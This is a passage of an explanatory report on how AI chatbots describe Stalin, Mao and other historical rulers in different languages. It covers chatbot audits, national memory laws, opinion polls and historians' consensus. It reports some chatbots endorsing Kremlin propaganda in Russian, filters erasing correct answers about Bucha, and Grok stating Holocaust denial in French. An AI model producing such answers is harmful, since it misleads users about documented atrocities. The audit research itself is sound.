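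If post-training is the main cause, the remedy is to change it, for example by having raters from several countries judge answers in each language. Bladon and Bent tested only a simpler substitute, an instruction telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible whichever countries were involved. On the question of who acted more justifiably, the instruction reduced the odds in China's favour from about 22:1 to about 4:1, which is still a clear preference. They did not test the instruction on other models.

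A developer could also make the answers match by having the model translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove the visible difference between languages but not the influence of powerful institutions on the training text. People asking about Stalin in Russian and in Ukrainian would then get the same account, the one the model had learned from English.

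## Chatbots in public use, refusals and laws on national memory

Most people who ask an AI model about Stalin or Mao do so through an app such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Alice, which is made by the Russian company Yandex. The model is only one part of the app. The company adds instructions that users don't see. The app may search the web and pass the results to the model. A filter, often a separate program, may check the question, the answer or both. Each part can behave differently in different languages, so an app may treat a question about Mao differently in Chinese and English even if its model doesn't.

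Audits can miss these parts when researchers connect to the model directly. Noels and colleagues addressed this for Google's Gemini by repeating all their questions with its safety filters at the default setting, which ordinary users of the app can't change. With the filters on, Gemini refused more often than any other Western model in the study, especially when asked about people from the United States or other developed countries. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, while DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about people born in China.

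DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, so the prompt language with the most refusals was not always the company's own. A low refusal rate also doesn't guarantee a full answer. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions. The omission finding is based on few people, because the models agreed closely enough to define an omission about crimes for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures.

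### One person's test of Stalin and Mao

Boris Smus describes a small test, done mostly by hand, in *Large and sometimes Oppressive Language Models (LOLs)*. He asked Grok, DeepSeek and YandexGPT in English, Chinese and Russian about the legacies of nine people: Stalin, Mao and Franklin Roosevelt; the serving leaders Putin, Xi and Trump; and the dissidents Alexei Navalny, Ai Weiwei and Edward Snowden. For each person, he asked for a single paragraph on whether the legacy was more positive or negative.

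DeepSeek refused to discuss Mao's legacy in English and Russian. In Chinese it answered, praising his "indelible contributions" to the new China and calling his thought precious spiritual wealth. The published part of the answer mentions none of Mao's mistakes that the Communist Party acknowledged in 1981.

The post says in one place that every model's answers about Stalin were slightly or strongly negative, but in another that YandexGPT's Russian answer was neutral. In both accounts, no answer was positive. Stalin was the only one of the three Russians on the list about whom YandexGPT gave an answer in Russian.

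Smus used a crude scoring method. He put the Chinese and Russian answers through Google Translate and used a program designed for tweets to rate the English text as negative, neutral or positive. He then placed the results on a five-point scale from −2 to +2 and compared them with a baseline that ChatGPT had written from each person's Wikipedia article. Such a program rates the emotional tone of the words, whoever they are about. A sympathetic paragraph about Navalny's imprisonment and death contains many grim words, which may be why nearly every answer about him scored as neutral.

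The questions also differed in meaning between languages. The English and Russian versions were about a person's legacy, but the Chinese one was about the person's influence on later generations. A historian could call Mao's influence on later generations positive and still consider his rule a disaster.

DeepSeek once praised Mao in Chinese and refused in two other languages, but the test has only one answer for each combination of model, question and language, so it can't show how often that happens. DeepSeek's refusals also followed no simple pattern, since it answered a question about Xi in Russian but refused in English and Chinese. The post is undated, though its remarks about Trump's presidency and the recent hype around DeepSeek suggest early 2025. The companies have since replaced their models.

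Grok, an American model, gave a strongly negative answer about Putin in English but neutral answers in Chinese and Russian. If that difference is real, filters in authoritarian countries can't explain it.

### Answers that disappear

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter may act after the user has started to read. Smus saw answers from DeepSeek and YandexGPT stop partway and a stock phrase appear in their place. YandexGPT's phrase was that there are topics on which it might be wrong and that it had better keep quiet.

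Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research project Policy Genome, filmed a clearer case. For an audit published in January 2026, he asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. According to his account, quoted in Nilsson-Julien's *Russia's war in Ukraine*, Alice first gave a correct answer in English, then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond.

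The model could therefore produce the correct answer, and another part of the system presumably removed it. An audit that saves only the final text would record a refusal and miss the removed answer, so tests of what a chatbot "knows" about Stalin should include screen recordings.

The table combines the figures in Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, with those that Nilsson-Julien reports.

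| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Refused 86% of questions | Mostly refusals or pro-Kremlin answers | Endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of answers, refused none |
| DeepSeek | Accurate or largely accurate | Accurate or largely accurate | Endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of answers, misleading in 14% |

Each language had seven questions, so 86% is six answers, 29% is two and 14% is one. Alice's results are still lopsided enough to be convincing, but DeepSeek's two answers in Russian could be partly chance. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. In 5% to 19% of cases, they presented a documented fact as a matter of perspective, such as by saying that who provoked the war depends on one's point of view.

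Alice let pro-Kremlin answers through in Russian and blocked at least one correct answer in English. DeepSeek's answers about Mao look similar, with praise in Chinese and refusals in other languages. A filter that blocks only answers that depart from the official account would produce both patterns. Neither test was designed to check for such a filter, and the DeepSeek evidence is only three answers.

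The Moscow Times (2024) reported that a senior Russian human rights official had criticised chatbots for dodging questions, including one about statues of Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Many Ukrainians honour Bandera as a fighter for independence, while the Russian state condemns him as a Nazi collaborator. The high refusal rate that Noels and colleagues found for YandexGPT in Russian dates from late 2024. By January 2026, Alice refused none of Samokhodskyi's questions in Russian. The questions and products differ, so this may not be a trend, but a company under political pressure may find it safer to give an approved answer than to refuse.

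### When an American chatbot refuses in Russian

Chatbots from non-Russian companies can withhold political information in Russian. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, compared ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard on questions about Russian, Ukrainian and American politics, in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine could find the information. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked Yandex data, the Russian authorities had issued.

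That match doesn't show that Google followed those guidelines. A company that wants to avoid trouble may block its chatbot from answering questions about Putin, and the authorities would list him too. Either way, if the prompt language alone triggers the refusal, someone in Kyiv who asks in Russian gets no answer, while someone in Moscow who asks in English may get one.

The chatbots also made false claims more often when prompted in Russian or Ukrainian than in English. Bard was more likely than the others to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini, Bard's successor, and found that it restricted political information beyond what Google had officially confirmed.

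### Later tests and the effect of search

More recent tests of consumer chatbots are more reassuring about plain falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

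Search can still bring state media into an answer. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that almost a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions about the war cited Russian state-attributed sources. The questions were in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, so the problem isn't limited to questions in Russian. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, also found chatbots passing on content from such outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). Some answers may cite these outlets only to contradict them.

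Russia Matters, a Harvard project, asked chatbots from five countries the same nine questions on 21 July 2026. Claude, Mistral's chatbot, DeepSeek and Alice all dated the start of the Russia–Ukraine war to 2022. Only the Ukrainian chatbot Lapathoniia gave 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. This is a difference between models, not languages, but it shows how the choice of a start date can leave out important events. A chatbot could similarly date Stalin's war from June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and leave out September 1939, when he and Hitler divided Poland.

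These audits show that filters and searches can make a chatbot's answers depend on the language, but they all concern current politics and may not predict answers about historical figures. Russian officials probably care more about what a chatbot says about Putin than about Stalin, and YandexGPT did answer questions about Stalin in Russian. Mao may be more sensitive in China, because the party he led still governs and bases its authority partly on his revolution. Auditors also can't assess verdicts on Stalin by counting errors, as they can with answers about Bucha.

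### Laws that reach a chatbot's account of the past

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", as Noels and colleagues note. The measures also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. A 2018 law on heroes and martyrs prohibits distorting or denying the deeds of people who fought and died for the nation, and since 2021 seriously insulting them has been punishable by up to three years in prison. In 2022 a court jailed the journalist Luo Changping for seven months over a post that mocked Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War. The 2018 law doesn't name Mao, but it makes it risky for any company to publish in China a frank account of the wars he led.

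Since 2014 Russia's criminal code has punished denial of the Nazi crimes established at the Nuremberg trial and "knowingly false" statements about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined a man 200,000 roubles under this provision for sharing a text that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland. A 2021 law also forbids equating the wartime goals and actions of the Soviet leadership with those of Nazi Germany.

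These laws leave much of Stalin's record open to criticism. A chatbot in Moscow can describe the executions of 1937 and 1938, which the Russian state acknowledges. Comparing Stalin with Hitler, or blaming him for his part in starting the Second World War, is riskier.

Russia also passed a law on AI models in July 2026. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes two categories of model. A Russian company must develop and fully control a "sovereign" model and host it in Russia, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components. Both must comply with Russian law and the country's traditional moral and spiritual values. The government may require public bodies and sensitive sectors to use only these models. Putin has signed the law (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026), and the rules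 on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027.

A model must pass a check against Russian law and those traditional values to gain either status, according to parts of the law quoted by a contributor to the Russian technology site LINUX.ORG.RU in *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026). Only developers of such models may train on copyrighted material without permission and use data from federal information systems. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* reports that the check will be voluntary and that passing it will give access to state contracts. The digital ministry had published draft rules for the check by 30 November, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026).

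The check therefore gives Russian developers a financial reason to avoid answers that might fail it, but it doesn't ban a foreign chatbot that calls Stalin a tyrant. Nobody yet knows how the check will apply to questions about Stalin. A 2022 presidential decree lists patriotism and "historical memory" among the traditional values, and these could justify almost any standard.

**Turkey.** A 1951 law makes insulting the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. In July 2025, after Grok had produced insulting answers about Atatürk and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of its content. Grok is unusually exposed to such orders because its public replies on X are posts that a court can identify and block. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security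 grounds* (2026) counts at least 12 blocked posts since February 2025. These posts concerned allegations about officials, politicians and public institutions, so the courts have used their powers for much more than protecting Atatürk's memory.

Germany punishes public denial of the Nazi genocide with up to five years in prison if the statement is liable to disturb the public peace. France has punished denial of Nazi crimes against humanity since 1990. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection against typhus, and Paris prosecutors added the statement to an existing investigation of X. A 2005 French law also required schools to recognise the "positive role" of French colonial rule, especially in North Africa, but the government repealed that clause a year later after protests.

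All these laws limit what a chatbot can safely produce, but they restrict different parts of a judgment. The German and French laws protect a finding of fact that rests on overwhelming evidence, so a chatbot that states the facts correctly doesn't break them. Turkey's law protects one man's reputation. Russia's 2021 law restricts a comparison, and historians need comparisons to decide how much responsibility Stalin bears for the war. Obeying all these laws would make a company's answers on Stalin worse, without removing anything of value from its answers on Auschwitz.

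### A Russian speaker in Riga

None of these laws depends on the language of the question. The Chinese measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, a Turkish court can order a block in Turkey, and the Russian laws are meant mainly for speakers and publishers in Russia. A Russian speaker in Riga is under Latvian law, which since 2014 has punished public denial or justification of Soviet or Nazi crimes against Latvia. An answer in Russian about Stalin's annexation of Latvia in 1940 could carry legal risk in Moscow and still be close to the account that Latvian law protects.

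A company can comply country by country, since it can usually estimate a user's country from the internet address or account. X already does this. Yılmaz's *From newspaper seizures to website shutdowns* reports orders against at least 1,270 X accounts in Turkey in September 2026, 90% of which became inaccessible from Turkey. People in Berlin who read Turkish could presumably still see them. A chatbot filter based on language would restrict those readers too, and would miss someone in Ankara who asks in English.

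Language filters also affect people who choose to use a foreign service. Nilsson-Julien quotes Samokhodskyi's warning that Russian-speaking EU citizens may still use Yandex because it is familiar and in their language. They then receive answers built for the Russian market, although no Russian law requires Yandex to mislead people in Latvia about Bucha.

A law that applies only within one country can still affect how models answer in a particular language, because censorship changes the text that models learn from. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, which found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in simplified characters, but not in traditional ones. People in Singapore and Malaysia also read simplified characters, so a model may give them an answer about Mao shaped by Chinese censorship, even though China's laws don't apply to them.

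## What opinion surveys say about Stalin, Mao and other national figures

If a chatbot describes Stalin more kindly in Russian than in Ukrainian, it may be reproducing what most speakers of each language think of him. Opinion surveys show how much those views differ, although pollsters sample the residents of a country, not the speakers of a language.

### Stalin in Russia and Ukraine

The Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, and the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) have for years asked people the same question about how they personally feel about Stalin in general. The Holodomor Museum's *Poll* (2023) lists the seven answers KIIS offers: admiration, respect, sympathy, indifference, dislike or irritation, fear, and disgust or hatred. Both organisations count the first three as positive and the last three as negative.

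The latest Russian survey results come from the Levada Center's *Отношение к фигуре Сталина в июле 2026 года* (2026), and the Ukrainian ones come from Dovhaniuk's *Poll*, a report on the news site Babel.

| Attitude to Stalin | Russia, July 2026 | Ukraine, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59% | 3% |
| Indifferent | about 25% | 27% |
| Negative | about 8% | 57% |

KIIS interviewed 1,005 adults by mobile phone, and Levada usually interviews about 1,600 in their homes. Chance error in polls of this size is around three percentage points either way, so it can't explain a 56-point gap. But the "positive" answers include respect, which a person can feel for a ruler's power without liking him. In Russia, 44% chose respect, 8% admiration and 7% sympathy.

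The gap is also recent. In 2012, 28% of Russians felt positively about Stalin, and 23% of Ukrainians did shortly before Ukraine's revolution of 2013–14. The Russian figure rose to a peak of 63% in 2023, while the Ukrainian figure had fallen to 5% by the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion.

Part of the fall in Ukraine reflects a change in who KIIS can survey. Its 2023 sample left out Crimea, the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that Ukraine had lost before 2022, and people who had fled abroad since. The lost territories held roughly an eighth of the population in 2013. Even if everyone there had felt positively about Stalin then, about 12% of people in the rest of the country must have too, four times the present share. Many Ukrainians must therefore have changed their minds, or older admirers must have died without younger ones replacing them.

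Both organisations also ask whether people agree that Stalin was a "great leader". The Ukrainian figures in the next table come from LB.ua's *7% українців вважають Сталіна "великим вождем"* (2026), except the 2021 figure, which is from The Moscow Times (2021).

| Year | Russians who agree | Ukrainians who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | – | 27% |
| 2002 | – | 39% |
| 2016 | 28% | – |
| 2021 | 56% | 16% |
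| 2026 | 56% | 7% |

Ukrainians in 2002 were more likely to call Stalin a great leader than Russians were in 2016. Views in both countries can change, so a model trained on several decades of text in one language will have learned from periods when the majority held very different opinions.

The Russian and Ukrainian questions both use the reverential word *vozhd* for "leader", and the English translation loses that tone. People may also agree that Stalin was a great *vozhd* without approving of him. Only half of Russians with a negative attitude to Stalin disagreed with the statement, and some of the others probably took "great" to mean powerful.

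In Georgia, where Stalin was born, 45% of people agreed in November 2021 that a patriot should be proud of Stalin's Georgian origin. A later survey by the research organisation CRRC Georgia put the figure at 37%, according to New Dosh's *The percentage of citizens proud of Stalin has decreased in Georgia*. The question is about national pride, and someone could be proud that a Georgian ruled a superpower while regarding him as a murderer, so the 37% is not comparable with Russia's 59%.

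### One country, several numbers

Levada has also asked Russians since 1989 to name the most outstanding people of all times and nations. Russia Matters' *Soviet Figures Still Dominate Russians' Most Outstanding Global Figures List* gives the full series. The share who named Stalin rose from 12% in 1989 to 42% in April 2025, when he came first, while the share who named Lenin fell from 72% to 28%.

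The share of Russians naming Stalin had already reached 42% in October 2012, so those two end points don't show a steady rehabilitation. Only 28% felt positively about him that year, which means at least one Russian in seven would have named him without feeling positively about him. Positive feeling then more than doubled, yet the share naming him ended where it had been in 2012. The question seems to measure prominence as much as approval. The same ambiguity arose in an audit of models, with the Mandarin term for "role model".

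Simon Saradzhyan, who wrote the Russia Matters article, contrasts the Russian list with YouGov polls in which Albert Einstein was the most popular historical figure among both Americans and Britons. He infers that Russians are more inclined to choose state leaders. He may be right, but YouGov measures how many people like each figure, while Levada asks people to come up with the names of outstanding figures themselves. A Briton who dislikes Napoleon might still name him as outstanding.

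The most heated argument about such figures followed a Levada poll of March 2019. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that 70% of Russians thought Stalin had played a positive role in the country's life, up from a previous record of 54% in 2016, and that 19% thought his role was negative. Levada also asked respondents how they felt about him, and DFRLab's *Stalin Revived and Admired in Russia* (2019) reports that 41% felt respect, 6% sympathy and 4% admiration, or 51% in all. Within the same poll, asking about feelings instead of Stalin's role lowered the positive share by 19 points.

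The political scientist Vladimir Gelman objected to a third Levada question, on whether the "lofty goals" and rapid results of the Stalin era justified its human toll. With that wording, 46% said yes and 45% said no. Trudolyubov, a Russian journalist writing for the Kennan Institute in Washington, compared this with a 2014 poll by the Public Opinion Foundation, which often works for the government. In that poll, only 17% said anything could justify mass political repression in the Soviet period, while 53% said nothing could.

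Gelman has a point, because a question that mentions lofty goals and quick results includes arguments in Stalin's favour. But the wording may not explain the whole 29-point difference. The polls were five years apart, and "human cost" can include soldiers and overworked builders as well as people the police shot. A Russian might accept the losses among soldiers and builders but condemn the shootings.

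Other critics attacked the theory behind the Levada Centre's work. Its founder, Yuri Levada, had argued that the Soviet state produced a conformist personality type, the "Soviet man", and his successors still used the idea to interpret their results. In an interview with Trudolyubov, Lipman suggested that the centre's sociologists often sounded judgmental about their fellow citizens. Lev Gudkov, then the centre's director, replied that the critics' hostility had nothing to do with method and came from a generation that disliked what it saw in the mirror.

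That reply doesn't answer Gelman's objection, which was about method. Still, Trudolyubov concludes that bias among the sociologists can't account for the 70%, and the evidence since then supports him. The question about feelings is neutral and offers three negative answers, yet responses to it show the same upward trend. When KIIS published its 2023 results, its director called Russian society "morally degraded", a moral judgment that survey percentages can't confirm.

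The critics also disagreed about what people meant by their answers. The political scientist Yekaterina Schulmann compared the Stalin of popular memory to King Arthur, a legend who would punish today's greedy officials. On this view, praise for Stalin is a complaint about the present government. That explanation fitted 2019, when trust in Putin was falling, but it fits later data less well. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of Russians who named Putin as outstanding rose from 15% to 31%, and Stalin's share rose too. In July 2026, people who approved of Putin were slightly more likely than average to respect Stalin.

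News reports add further selection. Dushakova (2020) found that journalists covering the 2019 poll in Russian-language media merged different answers into one category and looked for record highs and lows, sometimes comparing results from different questions. A reader could therefore see the share of Russians who "approve of Stalin" reported as 51% or 70% and mistake the gap for a change of opinion. Researchers auditing models could easily make the same mistake. If they ask a model whether Stalin was a good leader, they can't check its answer against a poll about people's feelings towards him.

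### What people know, and what they will tell a pollster

Surveys record attitudes at one moment, and those attitudes depend partly on what people have learned. Kolesnikov (2021), in *Russia's History Wars*, describes a marked loss of knowledge among Russians. In 2005, 40% agreed that Stalin's purges had gutted the army's command before the German invasion, but by 2021 only 17% did. He attributes the change to state policy, citing a state news agency that cast doubt on well-established facts about the Soviet massacre of Polish officers at Katyn and called the prison camps a "ticket to a better life".

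Someone who has never heard of the purged generals can choose "respect", and so can someone who knows about them but thinks the victory matters more. Both answers count equally in the 59%, although better information might change only the first person's mind.

Levada's results by news source are consistent with this. Respect for Stalin was more common than average among people who follow television news (49%), while 18% of those who use YouTube channels had negative feelings about him, against about 8% overall. Television remains the main news source for over half of Russians, according to Levada's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), while no more than 5% regularly follow events on video platforms. In a sample of 1,600, that is at most 80 people, so the 18% is a rough figure. Critics of Stalin may also choose YouTube because they already distrust television.

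Russians' views of Stalin vary by age. Those aged 55 and over, many of whom went to school under Soviet rule, are the most likely to respect him (55%). Those under 40 are the most likely to be indifferent (33%). In 2023, 48% of Russians aged 18 to 24 felt positively about him, compared with 63% nationally, but only 8% of that age group felt negatively.

Some people may also hide their views. Russian law makes Levada label its publications as the work of a "foreign agent", and a cautious person might not want to criticise a victorious wartime leader to a stranger at the door. But fear probably can't explain most of the 59%. Anyone who dislikes Stalin but wants to stay out of trouble can choose "indifferent", and that share has fallen by seven points since 2018. Positive attitudes had also risen from 28% to 51% by 2019, before the censorship imposed during the war in Ukraine.

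A list experiment can estimate how many people give an answer they don't believe. Researchers show half the sample three harmless statements and ask how many of them each person agrees with, but not which. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I respect Stalin". Nobody has to reveal an opinion on any single statement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.1:

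2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5

About 50% of people would then respect Stalin. If 59% said they did when asked directly, roughly nine points of that would be pretence. But the method is imprecise. With 800 people in each group, nine points is about the smallest difference that could be distinguished from chance.

### Mao and the Party's own verdict

The best-known poll on Mao was run by the *Global Times*, a newspaper that is close to China's ruling Communist Party and has an interest in the result. In December 2013, just before the 120th anniversary of Mao's birth, it asked 1,045 adults in seven cities, "Do you agree that Mao Zedong's achievements outweigh his mistakes?" According to the South China Morning Post's *Mao's achievements outweigh mistakes*, 78.3% agreed, 6.8% strongly agreed and 11.7% disagreed. Nearly 90% said his greatest merit was founding an independent nation through revolution.

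The question repeats the Party's official judgment almost word for word. In June 1981, five years after Mao's death, the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on Party history. It held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political violence that began in 1966, but concluded that his contributions "far outweigh his mistakes". A newspaper close to the Party was therefore asking respondents whether they accepted the Party's position.

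The wording also hides large differences of opinion. Someone who thinks Mao was barely more right than wrong gives the same answer as someone who thinks he hardly erred. The South China Morning Post suggests that respondents viewed Mao even more favourably than the Party's formula of "70 per cent right and 30 per cent wrong". But this compares two unrelated quantities, the share of respondents who agreed (85%) and the share of Mao's record judged right (70%). Everyone who accepts the Party's formula would also agree with the survey question.

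A sample from seven cities also leaves out the countryside, where most victims of the 1959–61 famine died. Disagreeing meant contradicting the official position to an interviewer, so the true share of dissenters is probably higher than the 11.7% recorded.

Independent figures on Chinese opinion of Mao are hard to obtain because foreign organisations can run surveys in China only through licensed local firms, and officials can reject questions in advance. A list experiment would protect respondents, but officials could still reject the question. The evidence on Mao is therefore much weaker than the evidence on Stalin, whose ratings Levada has published for decades, whether they rose or fell. A model that judges Mao favourably in Chinese would match the *Global Times* poll, but that wouldn't show whether it matches what Chinese people privately think.

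### Empires, and languages that cross borders

Polls on colonial history show that adding one answer option can change the results considerably. In 2014 YouGov asked Britons whether the British Empire was more something to be proud of or to be ashamed of; 59% chose pride and 19% chose shame. In a poll it published in 2020, only 32% chose pride, while shame stayed at 19%. But the later poll also offered "neither", which 37% chose. Many of them might have chosen pride if "neither" had not been an option.

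Attitudes to an empire are at best indirect evidence of opinion about its rulers. Even a British poll on Winston Churchill himself would cover only some of the people who ask AI models about him in English. English is also an official language of India, where many people blame him for failing to relieve the Bengal famine of 1943. A Belgian poll on Leopold II would be an even poorer guide to French speakers' opinions, because the Democratic Republic of Congo has several times as many French speakers as Belgium, and more than half of Belgians speak Dutch.

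The Russian and Ukrainian polls allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Suppose that a share *w* of Russian speakers have the views of Russia's population and the rest have the views of Ukraine's:

positive share = *w* × 59% + (1 − *w*) × 3%

| Invented mix of Russian speakers | Positive | Indifferent | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from Russia | 59% | 25% | 8% |
| 90% from Russia, 10% from Ukraine | 53% | 25% | 13% |
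| 70% from Russia, 30% from Ukraine | 42% | 26% | 23% |

If Ukrainians make up more than about 16% of the Russian speakers counted, positive answers about Stalin are no longer a majority, though they are still the most common answers in all three rows. The realistic share of Ukrainians depends on who counts as a Russian speaker. It is far larger among everyone who can read an answer in Russian than among people who speak Russian at home.

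The calculation uses the KIIS poll of all Ukrainians as a stand-in for Ukraine's Russian speakers, who may think better of Stalin than the country as a whole. If 15% of them felt positively about him, the last mix would give 46%, still short of a majority. KIIS's *Attitudes Toward Stalin and the Soviet Past in Ukraine, 1991–2024* (2025), a public dataset that merges 18 surveys with 30,841 respondents, could improve on this guess. It records respondents' nationality and region, though these only roughly indicate which language they use. A full estimate would also need to include Russian speakers in Kazakhstan, Latvia, Israel and elsewhere.

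Ukrainian and Georgian are each much more closely tied to a single country, so national polls are a better guide to opinion among their speakers. A poll in seven mainland Chinese cities, however, leaves out people who read Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

### Each nation its own heroes?

Ukrainians' views of their wartime nationalists have changed as sharply as their views of Stalin. The Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists and the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, which pollsters usually group as OUN-UPA, fought for an independent state during the Second World War. Many Ukrainians honour them for resisting Soviet rule. Poles remember the Insurgent Army mainly for killing tens of thousands of Polish civilians.

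KIIS has asked Ukrainians how they judge the groups' wartime activity, and Euromaidan Press' *Nine in ten Ukrainians back constructive approach to Poland history dispute* compares two years.

| Judgment of OUN-UPA | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 48% | 8% |
| Positive | 19% | 37% |
| Hard to say | no more than 33% | 50% |

Negative judgments fell by 40 points, but positive ones rose by only 18. Half of Ukrainians now decline to judge. KIIS attributes this to a real gap in historical knowledge rather than concealed opinion. That may be right, but these answers call for the same caution as Russian polls. During the war with Russia, a Ukrainian who thinks badly of people who fought the Soviet army may prefer to answer "hard to say". The sample also no longer includes Crimea and part of the Donbas, where hostility to the nationalists was common.

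In June 2026 this history caused a diplomatic crisis. Ukraine had named a military unit after the heroes of the Insurgent Army, and on 19 June the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, stripped Volodymyr Zelensky of Poland's highest decoration. Zelensky sent it back by post the next day. KIIS interviewed people from 17 to 23 June. According to European Pravda's *Survey* (2026), it asked them which of four approaches to handling such disputes they supported most.

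| Approach | Share of Ukrainians |
|---|---|
| Each nation may have its own heroes, and the other should not interfere | 57% |
| Historians, not politicians, should work towards a shared view | 33% |
| Poland should adopt the Ukrainian view | 4% |
| Ukraine should meet all of Poland's demands | 1% |

The first answer was the most popular in every region, from 53% in the west to 66% in the east. KIIS calls it pragmatic and adds it to the second to conclude that nine in ten Ukrainians want a constructive approach. But the two answers have little in common, because choosing the first means accepting that the nations will go on disagreeing, while choosing the second means assuming that research can bring them closer.

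The first answer also combines two ideas. A Ukrainian might think that Poland is wrong about the Insurgent Army and still choose this answer because they believe the Polish president should not punish Ukraine over the name of a unit. The 57% therefore doesn't show that Ukrainians consider both accounts equally true. The question was also about how two governments should treat each other, not what a textbook or a chatbot should tell people in each country.

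The dates and sample size show that this was the same survey in which 57% of Ukrainians expressed a negative attitude to Stalin. KIIS asked about Poland when the disputed heroes were Ukrainian, and did not ask whether Russia may also have its own heroes. People who want Poland not to interfere over the Insurgent Army might answer very differently if the hero were Stalin.

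## What historians agree on and where they differ

A third of Ukrainians wanted historians, rather than politicians, to work towards a shared view of the wartime dispute with Poland. Leaving this to historians would help only if their agreement is better evidence about the past than agreement among voters or governments. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker explains when agreement among historians is better evidence.

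### When agreement is evidence

People may agree because they know the truth, or because they share a faith, a nation, an employer or a fear of the police. In the chapter *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, Tucker argues that agreement indicates knowledge when the group is large, varied and free from coercion. No single interest can explain why everyone in such a group believes the same thing, so shared knowledge is the best remaining explanation.

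Some invented numbers show why variety matters. Suppose historians in four countries all accept a claim. If it is true, the historians of each country have a 90% chance of accepting it. If it is false, they still have a 50% chance, for reasons peculiar to their country. Dividing the chance of agreement on a true claim by the chance of agreement on a false one gives:

0.9⁴ ÷ 0.5⁴ ≈ 10.5

All four groups are about ten times more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. But if they all follow one government's line, they count as a single group, and the ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8.

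In *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, Godfrey (2025) quotes Tucker's example of a group too small for its consensus to be trustworthy: a professor, her assistant, a former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Several hundred people in different places and institutions are usually enough. When only a handful of specialists understand a question, an outsider has to follow their reasoning instead of relying on how many of them agree.

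A consensus among historians doesn't have to be unanimous, but it matters who dissents. In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, Tucker observes that the historians who agree that the Holocaust happened include Jews and Gentiles, Germans and Britons, and people on the left and the right. The deniers are Nazis or Nazi sympathisers, and their politics explains their belief.

One reader of Godfrey's post fairly objected that this test only shifts the dispute to whether a claim's supporters are varied enough. The test helps outsiders decide whom to trust, but it can't replace the evidence.

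### Closed archives and frightened historians

Soviet historians' accounts of their own revolution changed from purge to purge, and their agreement on each version reflected what the Communist Party required at the time. Tucker argues that historians of many nationalities and political views, except Moscow-oriented communists, reached a consensus on Soviet history only as evidence became available to them.

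Memory laws are also a reason for caution about apparent agreement among historians. If few historians in Russia write that Stalin and Hitler jointly started the Second World War, the reason may be the risk of prosecution. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, but its law can't explain the consensus that the Holocaust happened, since historians in Britain and the United States, which have no such law, agree.

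When archives are closed, even historians who are free to write what they like may be guessing, or may all depend on the same few witnesses. Some of the disputes below narrowed when archives opened, but others have hardly changed.

| Ruler | Settled | Disputed numbers or causes | Classification or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin | His police shot hundreds of thousands of people in 1937–38, and his policies helped cause a famine that killed millions | Deaths missing from the police records; whether he meant people to starve | Whether the famine was genocide; how to weigh the terror against victory in 1945 |
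| Mao | The Great Leap Forward, his drive for rapid industrialisation, led to a famine that killed many millions | The death toll; how much he knew, and when | How far a ruler's aims can excuse the results |
| Leopold II | His regime in the Congo took hostages, flogged, maimed and killed people to obtain rubber | How far the population fell, and why | Whether the word "genocide" fits; how much guilt falls on a king who never went there |
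| Churchill | A famine in Bengal killed millions while his cabinet refused or reduced several requests for grain | Whether ships were available; how much blame belongs to officials in India | How to judge neglect in wartime, and weigh it against the defeat of Hitler |

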